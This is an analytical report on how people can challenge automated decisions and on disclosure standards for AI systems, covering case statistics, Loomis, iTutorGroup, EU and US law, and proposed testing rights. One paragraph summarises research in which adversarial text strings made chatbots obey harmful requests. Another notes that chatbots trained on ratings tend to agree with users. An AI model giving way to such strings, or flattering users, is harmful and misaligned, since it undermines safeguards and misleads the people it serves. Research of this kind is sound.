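Labels also help with false images, but less reliably. They reduce belief in the fakes that carry them, but many fakes are unlabeled, and some accurate posts lose credibility. Misplaced trust and emotional dependence mostly persist, because people can follow a chatbot's bad advice or grow attached to it even when they know it is a machine. Information about a chatbot's purpose or limits could do more to reduce misplaced trust. Contact with other people would probably help a lonely, dependent user more than a better label would.

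## From an explanation to a successful challenge

Even if a refused applicant knows that the bank used an automated system and what reason it gave, she still has to persuade someone that the decision was wrong. The reason alone is seldom enough. If her letter gives "insufficient credit history" as the reason, she may understand it and disagree, but the bank can reply that the system rated her history as insufficient, and she has no way to rebut that.

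Stewart (2026) says in *Beyond Explanation* that she lacks evidence. With evidence, she could check whether the system used the right data about her, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, or test whether different data would have changed the result. She could look into whatever she suspects instead of being limited to what the organisation chooses to put in an explanation.

### Five places where a challenge can fail

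Stewart divides failed challenges into five types, according to what the person is missing:

| Missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | An employer rejects an application without comment | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | A lender gives a reason that the applicant can't check | Access to data, similar cases or the system |
| A forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A mandatory appeal |
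| Standards | An appeal exists, but reviewers can decide as they like | Published criteria and precedents |
| A remedy | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on file | A duty to correct |

Stewart argues that most laws and research on explaining AI deal only with the first type. He presents the five types as a sequence in which each requires the one before it, but real cases don't always follow it. CK, the Austrian woman whom a phone company turned down, had a forum and won a ruling there in 2019, but years later she still had no usable reason. Some people with Robodebt bills had payslips, a partial reason for the debt, and a tribunal that ruled for them. The department then corrected their debts but kept using the same method on everyone else.

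### Stewart's 168 cases

To find out whether evidence matters more than explanation, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. They range from hiring and housing to policing and welfare benefits, and 48 were still unresolved. He counted a case as successful if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a court order or judgment for the person complaining, or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

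Among the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with at least partial access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without any access. In that case, California reversed the mass lockout of people from its unemployment benefits system in 2021, after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

Stewart also rated the explanation that people had received. The table gives the number of resolved cases that succeeded:

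| Explanation | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with evidence won about as often whether or not they had a good explanation. The four people with a detailed explanation and no evidence all lost, which is the most direct support for Stewart's argument. But four cases are very few. Even if such cases really succeeded 30% of the time, there would be about a one in four chance that all four would fail.

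The numbers are also inconsistent. The first comparison includes 10 failed cases without evidence, the table on explanations includes 12, and the full list of cases has 13. In one passage Stewart names three cases, including one against Macy's, as failures despite access to evidence, but his list records all three as having no access. These discrepancies make the exact percentages unreliable, but they would not eliminate the difference between cases with and without evidence, since the success rate without evidence is low whether it is 1 in 11 or 1 in 14.

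A more serious problem is that Stewart did all the coding himself, and the categories leave a lot to judgement. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer about evidence in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would have agreed. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the person could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if the claim stayed general. This rule tends to put stronger cases in the "with evidence" column by definition. A regulator's finding also counts as success, and regulators rarely make one without evidence.

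Some of the successes did not challenge a decision about anyone. One is a US government action against a company that falsely advertised a "robot lawyer". The New York Comptroller's review of how the city enforced its hiring law seems to appear twice, both times as a success with full evidence.

Even with perfect coding, selection would remain a problem. Suppose 100 people bring cases. Fifty have strong cases and win, and fifty have weak cases and lose, whether or not they obtain evidence. If 45 of the people with strong cases and 5 of those with weak ones obtain evidence, people with evidence will win 90% of the time and people without it 10%. That is close to Stewart's result, even though evidence has no effect on who wins in this example.

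Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly accounts for the pattern and that his data can't show that access causes success. His main argument is about fairness, and it is persuasive without the statistics. He argues that a challenge should fail because the evidence doesn't support it, not because the person never got to see it.

A challenge can also fail when the challenger has the evidence. The list includes six cases against online platforms. Stewart records full access in all six, but they all failed, he says because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

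### Loomis and iTutorGroup

Stewart uses two American cases to illustrate the difference evidence makes. In the first, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences that included a total of six years in prison.

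Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept the weight of each factor secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him. It noted that he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could have pointed out any mistakes. The court held that judges could consider COMPAS but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including about the secrecy and about studies suggesting racial bias.

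Loomis could therefore verify much of his data, but he couldn't compare or test anything. A defence expert said the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men with men and women with women. Rerunning his file with the sex changed to female would have shown how much his sex affected the score, but not which side was right about the reason.

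Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the program. Stewart misattributes the phrase to the court, as an acknowledgment of the program's opacity.

Evidence probably would not have helped Loomis much. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and Loomis did not argue that the judge's other reasons were too weak to support it. A successful challenge to the score might have discredited the program without shortening his sentence.

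In the second case, Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to iTutorGroup in early 2020 to teach English online to students in China, and its software rejected her immediately. As a test, she applied again about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, according to HR Dive, a trade news site that reported on the legal complaint. This time the company offered her an interview.

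Nobody had explained the rejection to Pincus, but she now had good evidence of the cause. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and had rejected more than 200 applicants this way. The company settled for $365,000, or less than $1,825 per applicant on average. Under the consent decree in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023), the company admitted no wrongdoing but may not screen American applicants by age or ask for their birth dates before offering them a job.

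Stewart credits this success to patterns in the company's decisions across many applicants, and lists the case as one with full access to evidence. But the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, shows that the two sides planned to exchange evidence about the rejected applicants in a second phase and settled before reaching it. One applicant's experiment seems to have mattered more than Stewart's account suggests.

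The experiment was unusually easy, though, because one change was enough to expose the rule. The law firm Seyfarth points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the software asked for a birth date and applied a cut-off, so it is debatable whether this was AI at all. Exposing a model that infers age from graduation dates, job titles and outdated software skills would take many more attempts.

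Pincus also had a federal agency to take up her case. In Stewart's resolved cases, government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their cases. People who had private lawyers or represented themselves lacked it in 9 of 32.

### What the law gives people now

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives an affected person two main rights. Article 15 lets her obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about her and, if it made an automated decision, meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect her. An organisation can still make them if the law authorises it, if a contract requires it, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can contest the decision, give her own view and demand that a human get involved.

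The word "solely" could have excluded many credit decisions, because one company usually calculates the score and another decides what to do with it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) dealt with both articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed her right to an explanation she could understand and held that national law can't automatically deny this right whenever a trade secret is at stake.

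After this ruling, someone in CK's position can check more than Loomis could. If a firm has treated her monthly income as an annual figure, a proper answer should reveal the error. But even if the firm tells her how different data would have changed the result, it chooses which changes to report. She has no right to test other changes herself, or to see how the firm scored anyone else. Article 22 also sets no standard for when a credit decision is wrong. Stewart thinks regulators could interpret "meaningful information" to include testing, but the Court did not interpret it that way.

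Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring or hiring, in a decision about them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't let them test the system or have the decision reviewed.

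It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It is outside the chapter of the act that lawmakers postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. Someone refused credit probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

In the United States, a lender must give the main reasons for refusing credit, as described earlier. If it relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy from the agency that compiled it and dispute any errors. This lets applicants check the evidence in the report, and Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million such disputes a year. However, the right doesn't cover what the lender does with the report. If the lender's software misreads an applicant's income, a dispute with the agency won't help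 her get the loan, because the

agency's file is correct.

### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes a legal right to do openly what Pincus did with a false birth date. After an algorithm plays a material part in a decision against someone, she would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the version that made the decision. She could change her application details up to 50 times and see each new score, with a margin of error and her rank among applicants. She wouldn't see the code or the training data. A counterfactual explanation also describes what a change would do, but the organisation picks the change.

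Stewart illustrates this with an invented applicant called Maria, who is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The employer's software gives her 0.42, and the pass mark is 0.60. She makes one change at a time:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" (newer software tools) | 0.69 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
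| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 |

Any of the first three changes would have got her past the pass mark, which would entitle her to appeal. The new name alone would not, but Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change moved her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the pass mark. A set of at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be grounds for appeal. The appeal wouldn't succeed automatically. The employer would have to justify the differences to an independent adjudicator, and saying it didn't know the reason for them would not be enough.

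Some of Maria's results are more convincing than others. An employer may have good reason to prefer engineers who know the newer tools, and Maria may not know them. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves this to the adjudicator. Even changing the graduation year isn't a perfect test, because nobody who graduated in 2011 could have worked for 25 years since then, and the software might be reacting to an impossible CV. But it is hard to see why that would raise her score so much, so the employer should at least have to answer.

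An employer might reply, much as the judge did in Loomis, that the score was only advice and that a manager had reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart answers that if the score influenced the manager, the employer has to explain it, and if it did not, the employer should explain why it uses the software.

### Gaming and cost

The usual objection is that people would use such a right to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 attempts are far too few to reconstruct a complex model. He also points to housing in the United States, where since 1968 testers have sent landlords pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. This testing did not lead to the cheating that critics might have feared.

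This addresses the concern that someone will copy the model, but not that an applicant will tell one useful lie. Suppose the lowest income at which the bank would approve her is between €0 and €50,000, and she wants to know it to within €100. She can find it in nine attempts by halving the range each time, and could then claim to earn that amount. This poses little risk to a bank that asks for payslips, but the risk is greater for anything the bank doesn't check. For fraud detection and national security, where a cheat could do much more damage, Stewart would let only licensed representatives or similar intermediaries run the tests.

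Organisations could cheat too, by making the test copy behave better than the real system. The same trick can fool explanation methods, as described earlier. Stewart compares it to carmakers cheating on emissions tests, and suggests unannounced checks by regulators, compulsory records of how the system handles test and live applications, and penalties if it handles them differently.

Stewart expects few people to use the right, which would limit its cost. The 8 million credit report disputes a year are spread among about 200 million consumers, a rate of 4%, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. Requests for personal data under the GDPR are rarer but cost €15 to €50 each. He estimates from these figures that the testing equipment would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system.

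These comparisons probably understate the cost of the right. The 4% is a share of everyone with a credit file, most of whom had no recent refusal to dispute. The estimate also covers only testing, not the appeals that would follow, which could be numerous. Stewart says that if a change had to move someone by 20 percentile points to count, about 8% of changes would trigger a review. He suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 tests. With 12 tests, each with an independent 8% chance of triggering a review, about 63% of the people who tested a system would have grounds for appeal, and his actual threshold of 15 points would raise that share. The true share would be lower if the same applications tended to trigger several reviews. Stewart treats the thresholds as starting points for regulators to adjust, and raising them would reduce appeals but miss some real discrimination.

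Many people would also struggle to know what to test. In housing cases, professional testers usually do this work rather than the families looking for a home. Stewart proposes running standard tests automatically on request, with a report in plain language, and funding public testing services for harder cases. Applicants would then only need to ask for the tests and read the results, but somebody would have to pay for the services.

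### Harms that no single case reveals

Testing one's own application can't reveal every unfair pattern. Suppose a bank's system penalises people who have moved recently, and reliable borrowers in one neighbourhood mostly rent and move often. The system wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers there and 5% elsewhere. If a refused tenant changes the neighbourhood in her file, the decision stays the same because the system doesn't use that information. If she changes her length of residence, the system approves her, but this only confirms the reason given in the bank's refusal letter. To find the disparity, someone has to compare the refusal rates for reliable borrowers in her neighbourhood and elsewhere.

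Predictions of crime raise the same difficulty. In Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as higher-risk than it was white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. A man with a high score who never reoffends can't settle the dispute from his own case, because even an accurate score will be wrong about some people. If a score correctly predicts that 60 of every 100 people who receive it will reoffend, 40 of them won't.

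Some people never learn that there was a decision to challenge. Stewart's list includes a US government case against Meta over the targeting of housing advertisements. Someone who isn't shown an advertisement for a flat isn't refused anything, so they have no reason to ask for a test. Stewart would give people only aggregate information about advertising systems, partly because he considers their effects less serious and easier to reverse, but this is doubtful for housing advertisements.

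Stewart presents individual tests as a supplement to audits of whole systems, and suggests that people pool their results to find patterns. An audit can find an average difference between groups, but that difference can't show that the decision about one applicant was wrong.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* objects to relying so heavily on individual rights. It argues that the right to an explanation has turned public accountability into a matter between one person and one organisation, and left out the public's say in which systems a government should use. US freedom of information law gives citizens a right to government agencies' records, but often not to the software and data of the agencies' private suppliers. In one study of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies, nearly half involved such suppliers. The essay therefore proposes that governments make data-sharing a condition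 of their contracts, so that people who have no decision of their own to appeal can also examine these systems.

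## Whether one disclosure standard can fit all systems

If a government made disclosure a condition of its contracts, the simplest rule would be to require the same short form for every AI system. The form might have six lines, covering the system's purpose, training data, accuracy, the main factors behind its outputs, its known limits, and how to appeal.

We can test the idea of a single disclosure standard on three systems: the bank's credit score from earlier, a tool that flags benefit claims for a city's fraud investigators, and a general chatbot. The answers in quotation marks are invented.

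| Line | Credit score | Benefit-fraud tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Useful: "predicts whether applicants will repay" | Useful: "selects claims for investigators to check" | No clear meaning: "helps with a wide range of tasks" |
| Data | Useful: "loans made from 2018 to 2023" | Useful: "results of past investigations" | Vague: "public web pages and licensed text" |
| Accuracy | Useful if all lenders measure it the same way | Misleading as a single percentage | No clear meaning without a task |
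| Main factors | Useful: "income, debts, length of residence" | Harmful if a cheat can fake them | No clear meaning, because they change with each conversation |
| Known limits | Useful | Useful, except for the kinds of fraud it misses | Useful, but any list is incomplete |
| Appeal | Useful | Useful once the claimant knows about the flag | Usually no decision to appeal |

### Where the answers stop making sense

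The chatbot's developer can't say much about its purpose because people will use it for things the developer never planned. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky argue in *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023) that transparency depends on understanding a system's purpose, and that it is harder to know what questions to ask about a general-purpose system. A company that builds a tax adviser on top of the chatbot could state the adviser's purpose precisely, so the duty to disclose it may belong to that company rather than to the model's developer.

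A narrow system's stated purpose can also be wrong. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and have experience of making them transparent. Only 68% of the 25 who answered the relevant question thought the measure their system optimised matched its stated goal. A bank might write "predicts whether applicants will repay" on the form when its software maximises profit, which could favour customers who pay late and run up fees. The bank would find it harder to dodge a question about what the software predicts or maximises.

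An expert can learn a lot about the two narrow systems from the data line. Loan records cover only people the bank approved, so the score may be less reliable for anyone unlike them. Past investigations reflect where investigators chose to look, so the fraud tool may have the same bias as the policing software described earlier. The chatbot's answer in the table is less useful because nearly every chatbot developer could give it. A full list of sources would be more informative, but probably only to someone looking for something specific, such as a novelist checking for her own books.

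Accuracy is the figure in a disclosure most likely to mislead. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit from a city and 1,000 of them are cheating. The city's fraud-detection tool flags 800 of the cheats and 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, which is 4,950 people. It classifies 94,850 people correctly, so the city can truthfully report 95% accuracy, though a tool that flagged no one would be 99% accurate. Of the people the city's tool flags, 86% have done nothing wrong.

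A bank can't fully measure the accuracy of a credit score, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A chatbot has no single overall accuracy, because any average depends on the mix of questions the tester asks. It might answer 95% of school chemistry questions correctly and 60% of questions about tenancy law.

The line on main factors has no general answer for the chatbot, because each reply usually depends most on the conversation so far. For the fraud tool, the answer could help cheats. If the city reveals that claims without receipts are more likely to be investigated, cheats will forge receipts.

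The entry for known limits may be the most useful part of the form. The warning "less reliable for people with under two years of credit history" would help both the applicant and the loan officer, and "sometimes invents sources" would help anyone who uses the chatbot for research. The city could warn caseworkers that its tool often flags people with irregular working hours, but the city would have good reason not to publish that the tool can't detect undeclared cash income.

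There must be a decision before anyone can appeal. A claimant usually doesn't know that software has flagged her, and the city may not want to warn her before it investigates. If it then stops her benefit, she needs the appeal line as much as a refused borrower does. Most wrong answers from a chatbot aren't decisions about anyone, but people still need a person to complain to if the company closes their account or the chatbot produces a false claim that they committed a crime.

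### What openness costs, and when the excuse is weak

Publishing an answer may do harm even when its meaning is clear. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) summarises a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and universities. It lists several drawbacks of transparency, including attacks that reconstruct a model or its training data, the loss of trade secrets, and the expense of compliance. Chen does not quantify these drawbacks, but other researchers have measured some of them.

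The best evidence on gaming comes from Colombia, which used a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that the number of households scoring just below the eligibility threshold jumped around the time local officials got the scoring formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, which suggests that some officials were altering answers to win votes.

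Colombia's poverty formula relied on answers that an official could falsify. The excuse for secrecy is much weaker when a factor is hard to fake or when somebody checks it, as a bank checks income against payslips. Rotterdam's former model for predicting welfare fraud had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, according to a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. A claimant can't change her age to avoid an investigation, so keeping the use of age secret would mostly have protected the city from criticism.

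The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies, to look for possible fraud. It kept the risk model secret, arguing in court that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Even a government with a good reason to keep a rule from the public therefore needs to let someone independent examine it.

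Explanations can also reveal private information about other people. A bank that explained a refusal by showing the applicant three similar borrowers who had defaulted would expose those borrowers' records. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that some feature attributions also helped an attacker work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Explanation methods that probe a model with altered inputs resisted the attack better. The risk is higher for a hospital or a fraud unit than for a chain of shops, because a person's presence in the hospital's or fraud unit's data can reveal an illness or an investigation.

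Privacy is a poor reason to withhold an applicant's own data from her. If a bank tells her that it recorded her income as €2,500 a year, it reveals nothing about anybody else. Error rates for large groups are also fairly safe to publish, though rates for a group of four people may not be.

Trade secrets are easiest to lose when a model is simple. Suppose a linear scoring model compares each applicant with the average one. An applicant learns from a letter that her income of €24,000 lowered her score by 6 points, and she knows that the average income is €30,000. She can divide 6 points by the €6,000 difference to find that the model gives one point per €1,000. If the letter lists every factor this way, a rival can copy most of the model from that letter alone.

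Withholding explanations doesn't fully keep a model secret either. A rival who sees only exact scores could copy a linear model with 20 factors by submitting 21 suitable applications, since there are 20 weights and one constant to find. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) used related methods to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML. The previous section's claim that 50 attempts are far too few to reconstruct a model therefore holds for complex models, but 50 could be enough for a scorecard unless the test copy gives only approximate scores.

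Some companies disclose a lot without losing their business. FICO, whose credit scores most large US lenders use, publishes the approximate weight of each factor in a score: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10%, and credit mix 10%. It keeps the exact formula secret. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify a lender's refusal to name even the broad factors it uses.

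Chatbot developers have a stronger security excuse for secrecy, at least about internal details. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used openly available language models to find strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers couldn't see, so access to one model's parameters had helped them attack another. But none of the six lines requires developers to disclose parameters. A developer can admit that its chatbot gives unreliable advice about drug doses without helping anyone attack it.

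A long disclosure can hide the one fact a reader needs. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky use the term "transparency fatigue" for the exhaustion and cynicism that too much information can cause. These problems are a good reason to put the most important facts on the first page, but a weak reason to withhold the rest, because a regulator or journalist may want all of it.

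### The case for one form

Lending shows how a uniform disclosure standard can help. Suppose a lender charges $100 in interest on a $1,000 loan that the borrower repays in 12 equal monthly instalments. The lender could truthfully call this 10% interest, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, and on average owes a little over half of it. The annual percentage rate, which takes this into account, is about 18%. Since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, US lenders have had to disclose that rate, so a borrower can compare two loans without understanding how either rate is calculated.

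Suppliers of AI systems can pick flattering figures in the same way. In the benefit-fraud example, "95% accurate" and "86% of the people it flags did nothing wrong" describe the same results. If the form lets each supplier choose a measure, few will choose the second. If a mediocre system has a 20% chance of looking good on any one measure, it has a 67% chance of looking good on at least one of five unrelated measures, and its supplier can report that one.

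A standard disclosure form also makes a law easier to enforce. An inspector can spot a blank line in seconds, but if companies choose how to inform their customers, the inspector has to argue about whether each method is suitable. Software can compare thousands of forms that share a format and find the suppliers whose figures are unusual. Companies save money if they can fill in one form instead of a different one for every state.

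Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that companies might welcome a single federal standard. In the same article, the trade group TechNet said its members support federal transparency rules that encourage public trust and innovation.

The argument for a common standard is strongest within one kind of system. A borrower compares loans with other loans, and a city buying fraud software compares it with other fraud software. Neither needs to compare a credit score with a chatbot, so most of the benefits of comparison would remain if each kind of system had its own form. But somebody would have to decide which category each system belongs to, and suppliers will prefer the one with the easiest questions. Employers in New York City have a similar freedom,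 because they decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

### Who decides what is appropriate

There are also good reasons to tailor disclosures. One is the differences between readers described earlier. Another, which Chen raises, is that low-risk systems may need only minimal transparency. Chen also sets out a market-based argument that companies often understand their users' needs better than a regulator would, and may disclose voluntarily to protect their reputations. That could work for a chatbot, whose users can switch to another, but someone whom a city flags for fraud isn't its customer and can't go elsewhere.

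Some researchers propose a "stakeholder-first" method. Builders list the people who need to understand the system, then work out each group's goal, such as checking that the system is valid or fair, or being able to contest its results. They then write down the specific question an explanation must answer before choosing a technical method. This order would prevent some common mistakes. For example, a bank that started with the applicant would see that a list of factors headed by her age gives her nothing to act on.

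The method's weakness is that it relies on builders to make the list. Portugal's employment agency uses a system that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors get explanations of the ratings and use them to choose help such as retraining. When the designers planned the explanations, they considered counsellors, policymakers and themselves, but not the unemployed people. Someone rated low-risk might want to argue that her risk is high, because a higher rating could get her better help.

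The builders whom Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky studied also focused more on making systems accurate and fixing faults than on helping affected people understand decisions, and their managers rarely prioritized transparency. Only 19 people completed the whole survey, which predates most of the current laws. But these builders already worked on transparency, so others probably paid it even less attention.

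Tailoring therefore gives someone discretion, which they may use badly. The main standards differ in how much discretion they give and to whom.

| Approach | What it fixes | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder-first method | The order of the steps | The builders |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | A vocabulary for describing systems | The organisation using it |
| IEEE 7001 | Five audiences and a scale for each | Whoever sets the target levels |
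| Article 13, EU AI Act | Topics that the instructions must cover | The provider, subject to regulators |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Topics, readers and a public template | Mostly the European Commission |

ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard published in 2025, is a taxonomy of things that people might disclose about an AI system. It groups them by the setting in which the system works, the system as a whole, the model and the datasets. Companies that use it should mean the same thing when they describe training data, for example, which makes their documents easier to compare. The standard doesn't specify which of the listed facts they should publish.

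IEEE 7001, which an international association of engineers published in 2022, is more demanding. It covers autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots. A system gets a separate level from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other experts in legal disputes. For users, level 1 is roughly a good manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

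Because IEEE 7001 has separate levels for each group, a buyer could ask for a fraud tool with a low level for the public and a high one for investigators, and everyone could see that choice. But the standard is voluntary and leaves others to set the target levels. The levels also measure whether a system has certain features, not whether those features help. A chatbot that justified every answer would score well on the scale for users, even though the experiments described earlier found that such explanations can make people accept more wrong answers.

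Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, foreseeable risks, and human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups. These topics resemble those on the six-line form, but the instructions are written for the bank, so the refused applicant has to rely on other rights, such as those in Article 86.

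The postponement to 2 December 2027 described earlier covers Article 13 for credit scoring and for decisions about public benefits, a category that probably includes the fraud tool. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that providers would follow to comply. Until they do, providers have little guidance on what "appropriate" means.

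A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it can answer questions about loans. In addition to the chatbot notice under Article 50, the underlying model's developer has duties that began on 2 August 2025. It must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission could start imposing fines on 2 August 2026, but companies whose models were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties unless their models pose systemic risks.

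The Commission's template for the training summary is a compromise between disclosure and trade secrets. A developer must name its largest public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the volume of content collected. Small companies can give a shorter list. The novelist might learn from the summary that a model's developer had copied a site that hosts her books, but she wouldn't learn which books it used, and a rival couldn't rebuild the dataset from the summary.

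### The bills in Congress

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that two Democratic and two Republican US senators were putting forward a bill under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The bill is called the AI Systems Transparency Act, according to a press release from Senator Katie Britt that Targeted News Service carried on 28 September.

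In a December 2025 letter that Senator Britt's office published, the same senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI models. But the cards are less standardized than nutrition labels. Every food has a calorie count per serving, and manufacturers have to calculate it in much the same way. Developers largely choose which tests go into a model card, so two cards may have few figures in common.

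The disclosure bill's prospects are poor or at least uncertain. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election. Those talks seem to have been separate from the disclosure bill, which its sponsors had already introduced, but their difficulty suggests that agreement is hard to reach. The disclosure bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

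On 26 March, three members introduced a similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It concerns foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and many other products. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026), the FTC would decide what companies must publish about training data and algorithms after consulting other federal bodies, including the national standards agency.

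The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill would require disclosure of the computing power used to train and run a model. A company that built on someone else's model would link to the original disclosure and follow the FTC's rules for any significant changes it made. This is a sensible way to handle a chatbot's many uses, because a company that turned the chatbot into a tax adviser wouldn't have to describe training data it had never seen. Breaking the bill's rules would violate the FTC Act, but the bill creates no new penalties.

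Both bills would move some discretion from companies to the FTC. Chilson thinks companies might be wary of the agency's rulemaking, since critics accuse it of having become politicised. If the FTC writes the disclosure form, it could omit questions its political allies dislike.

A federal form could also replace stricter state laws. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. Under their plan, every company would still answer the same federal questions, so readers could compare the answers. But companies would lose some of the savings that attract them to a single national form.

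### A fixed core with layers

The obvious compromise is a short core that every supplier must complete, with additional sections for particular readers and risks. The core would have to leave out the items that the chatbot's developer couldn't answer. All three suppliers could say who is responsible for this use of the system, what the system predicts or maximises, how it is known to fail, and where to report a mistake or challenge a decision.

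The question about what a system maximises would be useful even for the chatbot, because many developers train their models partly to produce answers that people rate highly. A user who read this might realise why the chatbot agrees with her so often.

Under a standard with a shared core and added layers, the layers would differ by system. A borrower refused a loan would receive the reasons and the data behind them. A city using a tool to flag claimants would publish the share of those flagged who turned out to be innocent, and would show the tool's factors only to an auditor or a court. A chatbot's developer would report results for each kind of task, and any company that built on the chatbot would complete the core disclosures again for its own product. Each supplier would have to justify withholding an item, and an independent reviewer would check the reason.

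The EU already does something like this for general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a single documentation form that marks each item as meant for companies building on the model, the Commission's AI Office, or national regulators. The developer describes the model once, and each reader gets the relevant parts. However, the form isn't designed for people affected by the model, and the code only encourages developers to publish what they put in it.

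Evidence on whether layered disclosures help ordinary readers is mixed and comes mostly from privacy policies. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), McDonald and colleagues asked 749 internet users to find information in policies with different layouts. People who got a layered policy, with a short summary that linked to the full text, answered faster but less accurately than those who got an ordinary one. When the summary left something out, readers often didn't go on to the full text.

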